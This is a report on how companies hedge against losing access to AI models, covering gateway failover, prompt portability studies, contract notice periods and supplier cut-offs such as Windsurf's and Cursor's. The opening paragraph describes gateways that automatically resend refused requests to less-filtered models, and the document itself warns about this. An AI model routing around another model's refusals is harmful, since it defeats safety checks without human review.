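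Safety filters differ between providers, so one model may refuse a request that another answers. Gateways can pass refused requests to another model, and OpenRouter's advice for such refusals is to "try an unfiltered model". This helps a hospital whose questions about poisons keep triggering a filter. It also means that software automatically sends requests that one provider considered unsafe to a model with fewer safeguards, without anyone reviewing them. A company should decide which kinds of refusal it wants to override before turning this on.

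Small differences in error rate compound over long tasks. If an agent must complete ten steps in a row and each step works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. With a backup model that manages 97% per step, the task succeeds only about 74% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical and a real agent's steps are not independent, but the example shows how a replacement can look nearly as good on single questions and still be unusable for the job.

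### Experiments on moving prompts

Experiments so far suggest that a prompt tuned to one model usually does little harm on another, but that it is hard to predict which prompts will work well on other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles to individual models, then tested each prompt, unchanged, on the other models with the same puzzles. The receiving model's average score rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned to Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five others. A prompt tuned to a model called Jev raised the scores of all seven others. Some of these changes could be due to chance, and only four models showed statistically significant gains from a prompt tuned to another model.

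*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reached a similar result with older models. It tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks and ran them unchanged on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually beat the plain starting prompts, though by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used 400 items from a test of whether one statement follows from another. When a model received instructions tuned for a different model, its accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. About 90% of its answers matched those it gave without the borrowed instructions, so roughly one in ten changed even though the average barely moved. That finding is more useful than the average to a company planning a switch. An insurer, for example, would care about the changed answers, particularly if they all concerned the same kind of claim.

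*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as possible on one model and then ran them ten times on each of the others. Prompts shortened on Gemma-2-9b, a small model, kept 96.7% of the required behaviour on five other models. Those shortened on Qwen-2.5-72b, the largest model in the study, worked less well on other models, and those from the mid-sized Qwen-2.5-32b did worst. At a higher temperature, which makes output more random, the prompts from Qwen-2.5-32b worked on every model. Buying a backup of similar size or from the same family therefore doesn't guarantee that existing prompts will work on it.

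These studies probably underestimate how hard a real move is. They used narrow tasks with clear right answers, and three of them measured a tuned prompt against the receiving model's own starting point. A company that loses its best model needs to know how the replacement compares with that model, because a borrowed prompt can improve the backup and still leave it much worse than the original. Companies have the most to lose when they move a complete agent, with its tools and memory, from one provider to another, but there seems to be no published experiment that does this and measures what breaks.

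Rewriting the prompt for the new model is the obvious remedy, but correcting errors one at a time can overwrite instructions that other cases depend on. An engineer fixing the last hour's failures in an emergency is likely to make this mistake. To reduce this risk, *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats the task as a search for the prompt with the fewest errors on the new model that still stays close to the old prompt.

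### A regression test for the backup

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. To build one for a backup model, the insurer would collect several hundred real requests and remove personal data. The set should include rare and expensive cases, long conversations, tool calls and requests close to the limits of the safety filters. Staff would then write down what counts as a correct result for each request. Policy numbers and tool calls can be checked for an exact match. For a summary, staff would list the points it must contain, and a person or another model would check that they are there.

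The insurer runs the current model and the backup on the same requests, several times each because a model's answers can vary. It should compare the results request by request. Suppose that, out of 400 requests, the backup gets 22 wrong that the current model gets right, and the reverse happens on 16. The backup's accuracy is then 1.5 percentage points lower, a gap that could easily be chance. But if 15 of those 22 requests involve injuries to children, the insurer has found a problem that an average would not show. The insurer should also compare cost, speed and refusals.

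Keeping the current model's answers on file is important because nobody can run the model again for comparison once its provider has withdrawn it. On the evening of 12 June, Fable 5 customers without saved results had nothing to measure a replacement against. Companies can also lose the tests themselves. Stacklok warns that companies often keep their test suites and past results in one vendor's console, and advises buyers to try exporting them before signing a contract.

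Customers also need to test the switch to a backup model. LiteLLM used to let customers simulate a failure in its gateway, but this feature no longer works from version 1.85.0. LiteLLM now tells customers to cause a real provider error in a test environment instead. A rate limit or server error imitates an outage. To imitate a withdrawal, the customer can request a model that does not exist or use a cancelled key, which may well produce a different result. LiteLLM also advises testing answers that arrive piece by piece, because a backup cannot simply take over after the user has seen part of a reply.

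The computing cost of such a test is small. The main expense is the staff time needed to judge the answers and maintain a second set of prompts, and this expense recurs whenever either provider releases a new model version. A company with fifty applications is unlikely to do this for all of them, so it makes sense to start with those whose failure would stop the business within a day.

### What companies report about switching

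Surveys consistently show that most large companies use several models and that many find it hard to leave one, but nearly all of the surveys come from firms with something to sell. Zapier, whose software connects business applications and works with many AI models, asked 500 US executives how long switching AI vendors would take. In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, 89% expected to switch within four weeks, and 13% within a day. Two-thirds had already tried to switch, and 58% of those (about 38% of everyone surveyed) said the attempt failed or took significantly more effort than expected.

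The gap between expectation and experience is plausible, but the question combines moves that failed with moves that were only tedious, so the answers don't show how many companies were unable to move. The report is also undated. Zapier, which sells a neutral layer between companies' work and the models, concludes that companies need one.

Stacklok, which promotes open platforms for AI agents, warns that changing models is never cheap inside one vendor's system. Its white paper takes its figures from other firms' surveys, and they should be checked against the originals. The paper reports that 81% of companies run three or more model families "in production", but *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, gives that figure for models "in testing or production". The difference matters because a model that a company is only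 testing is not a backup. a16z, which invests in AI companies, also reported that the share had risen from 68% in less than a year and that switching costs were rising.

Older figures support this. According to Stacklok, Menlo Ventures found in December 2025 that 37% of companies used five or more models, based on a survey of 495 American decision-makers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the market has changed a good deal since then.

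In the largest of these surveys, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, shortly before the Fable 5 order. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* summarises the results. Of the executives, 71% expected difficulty switching their main vendor or model, and 81% expected severe or critical disruption from a seven-day outage. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions over two years. IBM sells software and advice for managing AI systems, so it benefits from such worries.

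In IBM's survey, 73% of executives called their companies intentionally multi-vendor, but 69% also traced the variety to separate decisions by business units, and 57% to leftover older systems. If the sales department uses one model and the legal department another, the company has two vendors but no backup for either. Counting companies with several vendors therefore overstates how many have a working hedge.

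Data from running systems avoids some of the problems of asking executives. The security company Snyk scanned 1.39 million code repositories at 3,044 enterprises, and Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that four providers accounted for about 71% of the models Snyk could identify. Open models made up 32.5%, but companies mostly used them for supporting work such as searching documents, so few could replace the main model. Nearly half of the companies had no declared model in their code and reached AI through other firms' products. Those companies cannot install a fallback because the product's supplier chooses the model.

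Okta, which manages employees' log-ins, found that the share of its customers with only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June 2026. The timing fits the Fable 5 order, but Okta describes a trend that was already under way, and subscribing to a second chatbot does not make it easier to move a company's own software to another model. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on measurements from more than a thousand customers, says teams could manage multiple models better. There is no published count of how often automatic failover happened or how often the product still worked afterwards. The gateway companies must have much of this data but have not released it, so the evidence that routing works consists mainly of manuals and vendors' assurances.

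### When both providers fail together

A second provider helps a great deal if the two fail for unrelated reasons and much less if one event can remove both. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each provider is lost for reasons of its own during a year, and s the chance of a common shock that removes both. Then:

P(both lost) = s + (1 − s) × p1 × p2

The first term covers years with a common shock. The second covers the other years, when the customer loses both providers only by coincidence. If p1 and p2 are both 2% and there is no common shock, the chance of losing both in a given year is 0.04%. With a 1% chance of a common shock, it rises to 1.04%, 26 times as high. These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the real probabilities. The table extends the example to other arrangements.

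| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|
| One provider, 1% common shock | 2.98% |
| Two providers, no common shock | 0.04% |
| Two providers, 1% common shock | 1.04% |
| Three providers, 1% common shock to all | 1.00% |
| Two providers, 1% common shock, plus a separate backup that fails 10% of the time | 0.10% |

In this example, a third provider exposed to the same shock adds almost no protection. A backup that the shock can't reach, such as a model on the company's own machines or a provider in another jurisdiction, cuts the risk by a factor of ten, even though it is five times less reliable than the others. The calculation assumes that the backup's failures are unrelated to the shock and that it is good enough to do the work.

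The conclusion does not depend much on the value of s. A common shock adds more to the risk than coincidence does once its chance exceeds about 0.04%. In June 2026, the US government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI for five days. That makes it hard to argue that the chance is below 0.04% for companies that need the most capable American models. Only a much broader shock would cut off companies content with older models, and none occurred that month.

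Two providers could also fail together without any government action. Both may rent machines from the same cloud company. An outage at one can also overload the other, which starts to reject requests when thousands of gateways redirect their traffic to it within the same minute. How often any of this happens is unknown, because there is no public record of how outages at different providers coincide.

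### The gateway as a new point of failure

All requests pass through the gateway, so a customer who uses one adds a single point of failure that can cut off every model behind it. In August 2025, a database problem stopped OpenRouter's routing for about 50 minutes. The outage lasted roughly 0.01% of a year, far less time than the Fable 5 suspension. OpenRouter is open about the failure and recommends that customers build their own retries and watch its status page. Retries would have helped little during the outage, but a direct connection to one provider would have kept the most important requests moving.

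A break-in is more serious than an outage, because a gateway holds the keys to every provider the company uses. In March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python software. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, forwarded the warning to a security mailing list, citing the official advisory. The added code stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on, including those for cloud services and databases. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

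PyPI blocked the package quickly, and Willison (2026) estimated that people could have downloaded the altered versions for only a few hours. Luck helped expose the attack quickly, because a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until computers crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. LiteLLM's developers suspected that the attackers had come in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing new versions, and paused releases while they investigated. The number of affected companies is not public, and monthly downloads are a poor guide because automated systems download the same package many times.

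To recover, the victims had to replace every key that the thieves might have copied. A company with a gateway has to replace the keys for its main provider and all its backups on the same day. Until the new keys are in place, it must either run on keys that a thief may also be using or stop the service, which interrupts its access to every provider, including the backups it kept in case it lost one.

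Companies that had fixed the version of each component in advance fared better. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice to the Turkish university's users, relays a statement from LiteLLM's developers that customers running their official packaged gateway were unaffected, because it specified exact versions and did not pick up the altered ones. Fixing versions requires no extra software, but somebody then has to install security updates deliberately. A company can limit the remaining damage by giving each application keys with a low spending limit. It can also store one provider's key outside the gateway, so that it can connect to that provider directly if the gateway fails.

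## What contracts promise about notice and continuity

A company needs weeks to prepare and test a backup model, so the length of notice its provider owes it matters. The large providers usually give two to six months' notice before they retire a model. But they reserve the right to suspend a customer immediately, and their standard terms promise nothing to a customer if a government tells the provider to cut that customer off.

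### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic told developers using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 that both models would retire on 15 June. That gave them 62 days' notice, and Anthropic promises 60 for any publicly released model. The models still worked until 15 June, although Anthropic no longer recommended them.

Customers could have started preparing before the April notice. Anthropic publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, and for Sonnet 4 this was 14 May 2026. Anyone who had looked it up knew that the model might be retired before the end of the summer.

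Customers first need to find every place that still uses the old model. Anthropic lets them download their usage by model and API key, which shows which applications need attention. Some of those applications may belong to other companies. Make, which sells office automation software, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated task naming either deprecated model would fail, and suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6.

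Customers who bought the models through another company could lose them sooner. Snowflake, a data-storage company that also sells access to models, planned to drop Opus 4 on 1 May and remove Sonnet 4 from several products on 19 May, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Those dates were 45 and 27 days before Anthropic's own. Snowflake also planned to drop two of OpenAI's open-weight models on 1 May, though customers could still download those and run them elsewhere.

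That summer, GitHub (2026) similarly gave a month's notice that Copilot, its coding assistant, would lose four Claude models on 1 September. One was Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic kept running until the end of November. Another was Sonnet 4.6, which Make had recommended as a replacement and for which Anthropic had not announced a retirement date. GitHub made an exception for individual subscribers who had paid for a year. A customer can therefore count only on the notice in its contract with the company it pays, which may be shorter than the developer's.

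Anthropic's notice periods have settled near the minimum. The dates below come from its list of past model retirements, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Claude model | Announced | Retirement date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 and Instant | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 63 |
| Claude 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
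| Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

Customers who planned around the six months' notice they got in early 2025 would have been unprepared for the shorter notice given a year later. The first retirement, in 2024, also came with only about two months' notice, so the longer periods may have been the exception.

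### OpenAI's longer notice, and its exceptions

OpenAI promises more notice than Anthropic, with a minimum of six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, such as those tuned for coding. Preview models, which OpenAI advises businesses not to depend on, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if it has safety or compliance concerns. It also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a gateway could warn its owner.

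OpenAI sets these notice periods in a policy on its website, which it can edit. In June 2026 the policy, *Deprecations*, had no separate rule for image models, and OpenAI gave customers of GPT Image 1.5 six months' notice. The rule was still the same in early August. By mid-November OpenAI had cut the minimum notice for image models to three months. It had already applied the new period to GPT Image 2, which dates from April 2026 and will shut down in February 2027, before it is ten months old. OpenAI had also removed a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forces an early retirement.

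OpenAI does not always appear to follow the policy either. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, and both appear to be generally available models. In April it had given six months' notice for an older version of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1. One customer described the January shutdown on OpenAI's developer forum as "without required notice". OpenAI may have a reason for the shorter notice, but it did not publish one with the dates. Whether the notice was legally required depends on whether the customer's contract includes the policy. A buyer who needs six months' notice should have that written into the contract.

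A company can retire a model from one product and keep it in another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, people who use these products through a subscription were to lose the model on 14 October 2026, while developers calling it through the API would keep it. OpenAI's entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of such announcements, confirms the retirement on that day. In mid-November, OpenAI's list of API shutdowns still did not include the standard GPT-5.5 model. So if two programmers at the same firm were using GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, one through a subscription and the other with an API key, only the second could have kept using it.

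OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April in custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that organisations build within ChatGPT. The API will keep GPT-4o for eleven months longer than ordinary ChatGPT did. Administrators can sometimes turn older models back on, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* limits this to a transition period, and the list of available models may shrink as that period ends. A business that builds a process around one model is better protected through the API than through a chat subscription.

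Users have also kept a model available longer by complaining. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after paying subscribers objected, although no contract required it to.

### What the standard terms allow

Retirement policies cover planned changes. For anything else, a customer has to look at the provider's general terms. The table gives the notice periods described above and summarises the general business terms as they stood in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and a signed contract with a large customer can override them. Microsoft appears as the reseller because it sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its 60-day notice and 365-day minimum come from Microsoft's *Model retirements*.

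| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | A published date, usually about a year after launch | 60 days, and no retirement within 365 days of launch |
| Immediate suspension | For security risks, legal requirements and serious breaches | For attacks, breaches, legal bars and sharply higher costs | For security risks, legal requirements and some breaches | For security risks and breaches of the usage rules |
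| Changes to terms and usage rules | 30 days' notice if material | Usually 30 days' notice | Usually 30 days' notice if material | Mostly fixed for the length of a subscription |
| Ending the contract without cause | Depends on the customer's contract | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice; existing subscriptions run on |
| Government orders | May suspend or end service | May end service immediately | May end service immediately | May change or end a service in the country concerned |
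| Most the customer can recover | About 12 months' fees | About 12 months' fees | About 12 months' fees | About 12 months' fees |

In an emergency, the shortest notice period in a contract matters most. A customer may get 60 days' notice before a model is retired, but Anthropic's 2025 terms also allowed the company to end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It could suspend service with no minimum notice if supplying the customer became unlawful or much more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers stopped supplying it. Anthropic promised only reasonable efforts to notify the customer and accepted no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

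OpenAI promises large organisations slightly more when it suspects misuse. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* commits the company to telling a customer when it restricts their usage and to restoring access if it finds no violation. OpenAI does not promise to warn them beforehand or to finish its review by a particular date.

Damages are usually far smaller than the customer's loss. Suppose a company pays a provider $200,000 a year and loses $3 million in sales because the model behind its product disappears. The cap limits its claim to about $200,000, and most standard terms exclude lost profits. The company would also have to show that the provider broke the contract. Suspending service to obey a lawful order is not a breach under any of these terms, so the customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could probably claim only the fees they had paid for service they did not get.

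### What a large buyer can negotiate

Large customers can ask for better terms. The table shows the effect each term would have in an ordinary model retirement and in a case where the law barred the provider from serving the customer. The entries are inferences from how such clauses work, because providers and their largest customers seldom publish their contracts.

| Negotiated term | In an ordinary retirement | If the provider may not serve the customer |
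|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Gives more time to test a replacement | Nothing, because the order overrides the notice period |
| Fixed model version | Keeps the same model running until an agreed date | Nothing, because the provider still runs the servers |
| Transition help | Provides engineers to adapt prompts and tools | Probably nothing, because help may count as a forbidden service |
| Export of training data and logs | Gives the customer material for building and testing a replacement | Works if the customer already has the copies |
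| Refund of prepaid fees | Returns unused money | Returns money but no service, and sanctions can block the payment |
| Escrow of application code | Lets the customer maintain a failed supplier's software | Works only if the release is legal and the software does not call a banned model |
| Escrow of model weights | Lets the customer run the model itself | Works only if the copy and its release lie outside the order's reach |

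A fixed version is the easiest of these to obtain, because OpenAI already offers something like it. Some developers can buy dedicated capacity, meaning computers set aside for them alone, and keep using a model after its public shutdown date. OpenAI does not publish a price and tells customers to contact its sales team. For a hospital that has spent a year getting a system approved, paying for another year of the old model may well be cheaper than repeating the approval.

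Export rights are more urgent for customers who have fine-tuned a model, that is, trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as the model it was built on. The customer can keep its examples and train another model on them, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning, and it will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 lose that model eight days later, and any that have not trained a replacement will have to go to another company or arrange something privately with OpenAI.

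Customers can also lose the tests they need to check a replacement model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would close Evals, its service for testing models, on 30 November. It also planned to stop storing customers' reusable prompts that day. Customers had almost six months to move this material. A customer whose account is suspended may have no time, so a weekly copy is better protection than a right to collect data after the contract ends.

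Escrow is an old arrangement in the software business. The supplier gives a copy of its code to a neutral company, the escrow agent, which hands it to the customer if a named event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy. Escrow could have helped the Los Angeles school district when the company behind its chatbot collapsed. For a large AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the software that runs them and setup instructions, and the customer would need suitable computers and staff. A developer would have good reason to refuse, because rivals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal the weights from the agent.

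There seems to be no public case of a leading AI laboratory agreeing to put its weights in escrow for a customer. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of past models long term and hopes to make those models available again one day, but it keeps the copies itself, and no customer can demand one. Customers asked OpenAI on its forum to publish the weights of Sora 2, a video model it was shutting down in September 2026 without naming a replacement. The request drew four replies, and OpenAI does not appear to have agreed.

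Microsoft comes closest to having such a right. An agreement it announced with OpenAI in October 2025 lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032. Microsoft got this access as an investor of many billions of dollars. The licence could let it keep running the models if OpenAI failed, but both companies are American, so a US order could stop them both.

Escrow is mainly a hedge against the provider's insolvency. Storing the weights abroad would not necessarily get around a government order restricting access. American export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, and a foreign escrow agent that broke them by releasing the weights would risk penalties. Giving a foreign customer the complete model would also go further than letting it send questions to the model, and the Commerce Department restricted even that in June 2026.

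### Microsoft's promise to European governments

Microsoft has made the most detailed public promise about continuity of service in the face of a government order. On 30 April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced commitments to Europe, where politicians had begun to worry that the US government could use American cloud companies as leverage. Microsoft promised to contest promptly, including in court, any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission so that they could enforce it.

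Smith also said that if Microsoft lost in court, it would name European partners to keep services running, store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and give the partners the legal right to use that code. This is close to software escrow, except that Microsoft chooses the partners and a court decision against it triggers the release. Microsoft was already working with two such partners, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, which use its technology to run separate data centres for public bodies.

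Microsoft's promise offers more than an ordinary contract clause because it includes a plan in case the lawsuit fails. But it is narrower than some headlines suggested, since it covers only orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and the binding version is for governments. A private European company benefits only if Microsoft's resistance keeps the whole service running or if the company negotiates a similar clause.

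### The International Criminal Court's email

A dispute over one email account made European governments take the risk more seriously. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, starting with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to sanctioned people. In May, two weeks after Smith's announcement, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

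Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two versions are mostly compatible, since Khan lost his Microsoft account but the court kept its service. It remains unclear who disconnected him, and whether the court agreed willingly or because it feared losing the rest of its Microsoft services.

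Microsoft told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that it had since changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations, and that four judges whom Washington sanctioned that month had kept their email. If so, the company read the same sanctions less strictly, which shows that a customer's access can depend heavily on how a provider's lawyers interpret the rules. The court did not rely on those changes. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

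Microsoft's new promise might not have helped Khan. The sanctions targeted a person and did not order the company to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, so they probably would not have triggered its duty to go to court. A European official whom the United States sanctions in the future could be in the same position.

Microsoft's commitment covers only orders addressed to Microsoft. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent its order against Fable 5 to Anthropic, which itself ran the service that offered the model through Microsoft's cloud. European customers who used that service lost access along with everyone else. The commitment presumably would not cover an order to OpenAI either. Microsoft promised to store its code in Switzerland but did not mention the weights of any AI model.

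No government is publicly known to have ordered Microsoft to shut down its European cloud, so the main promise has not been publicly tested. A company that challenges an order normally has to obey it in the meantime, unless a judge suspends it. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 had produced no ruling when access returned eight days later. Microsoft has far better lawyers and more influence than Legion, but even eight days without its systems would put a hospital or tax office in serious trouble.

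The backup code is even harder to assess. To restore a cloud service from it, a partner would also need data centres, the customers' data, engineers who know the system, and ongoing security updates that Microsoft might no longer be allowed to provide. Bleu and Delos meet some of these needs in France and Germany. There seems to be no public record of a partner rebuilding a working service from the Swiss copy, even as an exercise.

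## Windsurf and Cursor: coding tools facing a supplier's cut-off

A provider may also want to end a contract because another company is buying the customer. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude for this reason in June 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor. Windsurf and Cursor are code editors in which a programmer describes a change and an AI model writes it. Both companies bought access to models from several providers and resold it in their subscriptions, and those providers also sold their own coding tools.

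### Two takeovers and two notices

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic then told Windsurf it was ending nearly all the capacity it sold the startup for three Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed the takeover reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, although Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

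Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the sale at that point, and it later fell through. In July, Google hired some of Windsurf's staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the business (Sandbox Labs AI's *Platform Play* (2025)). Within days, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again. The timing supports Kaplan's main explanation, since a shortage of computing power is unlikely to have ended that same week. Anthropic was also already supplying Devin.

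SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and it gave notice two weeks later. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything.

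| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer | OpenAI, in a reported deal that collapsed | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| Existing models | Free and trial users lost Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet at once; paying users faced possible shortages | No loss before the proposed date of 12 November, and none after it |
| New models | No direct access to Claude 4 at its launch | No future OpenAI models |
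| Customers' own access keys | Still worked | Still worked |
| Outcome | Direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for paying users from 16 July 2025 | New agreement on 2 December 2026 |

OpenAI did not carry out its planned cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, published by the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX dropped the Cursor name on 30 November and renamed the editor Grok Build. Two days later OpenAI announced that its models would stay in the editor. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams and said that the deal strengthened protections for the use of its models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The companies did not publish the protections or the price.

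Cursor's subscribers probably went without OpenAI's newest models for at least two months before the December deal, though OpenAI may have made an exception that it did not announce. OpenAI had refused to supply future models, and Cursor announced the GPT-6 family only with that deal. Replit, a competing service, had offered GPT-6 Sol since 25 September. Windsurf had the same problem with Claude 4, which Cursor and Devin received at launch, as The American Bazaar (2025) reported. A tool that sells itself on having the best models may lose more customers by missing a new release than by losing an old version.

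OpenAI has not explained why it became more accommodating. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular coding tool before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion and perhaps to rent data centres to OpenAI.

### Why a supplier might refuse, and why customers are suspicious

A rival that owned a reseller could use the huge number of model answers passing through it for distillation. OpenAI had better grounds for this worry than Anthropic did, because Musk's admission concerned distillation and SpaceX was developing the competing Grok models, whereas Anthropic was acting on reports of a sale.

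The takeover reports also do little to justify giving Windsurf less than a week's notice. Windsurf had already been handling Claude's answers for months, so OpenAI could have learned little more from a few extra weeks of access. A shortage of computing power would better explain the hurry, but Kaplan gave it as the secondary reason.

OpenAI also made a safety argument, saying that more capable models, starting with Astra, gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used them. A provider that sells through a reseller relies on the reseller to notice and stop misuse, which is difficult if the provider does not trust the reseller's owner. The December agreement combined renewed access with stronger protections, which is consistent with this concern. But the two companies may equally have decided that they could make more money together, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more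 while the terms are secret.

Customers are suspicious because the supplier that judges whether a reseller is trustworthy also gains when programmers leave that reseller. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, described OpenAI's decision as turning model access into a competitive tool and argued that it strengthened Codex. OpenAI also planned to let developers keep using its models in Cursor with their own accounts. This plan fits poorly with a fear of copied answers, since Cursor would still receive them, although individual accounts may make large-scale copying easier to spot.

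The suspicion extends beyond code editors. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which competes with its partner Figma's design software. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the launch convinced startup founders that Anthropic might compete with them next.

The owner of a tool that offers a choice of models can also have a conflict of interest. SpaceX added Grok to Cursor's plan for larger teams, which Forkast (2026) interpreted as an attempt to do without outside model providers. Grok Build says it will keep supporting other companies' models, but SpaceX earns more if customers choose its own.

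A company that buys such an editor for its programmers has little control over which models the editor offers. The State of AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the models available in Cursor were about to change because of a clause in a contract that Cursor's customers had never seen. The customers could not have prevented this by following OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI objected to the new owner.

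### Three hedges for a company that resells models

The simplest precaution is to offer models from several suppliers. When Windsurf ran short of access to Claude, it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. This works only if users accept the alternative, and many programmers at the time considered Claude the best model for code. In Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf argued that its value lay in the product around the model, such as its understanding of a customer's existing code. But it still called Claude one of its recommended models and kept looking for more access to it.

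A takeover can also lead a coding tool to lose several suppliers at once. The obvious suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all sell coding agents themselves, so if one AI developer buys the tool, the others have a similar reason to stop supplying it. No other large supplier is publicly known to have followed OpenAI in giving Cursor notice. Anthropic may have had a particular reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, since it reportedly pays the company $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

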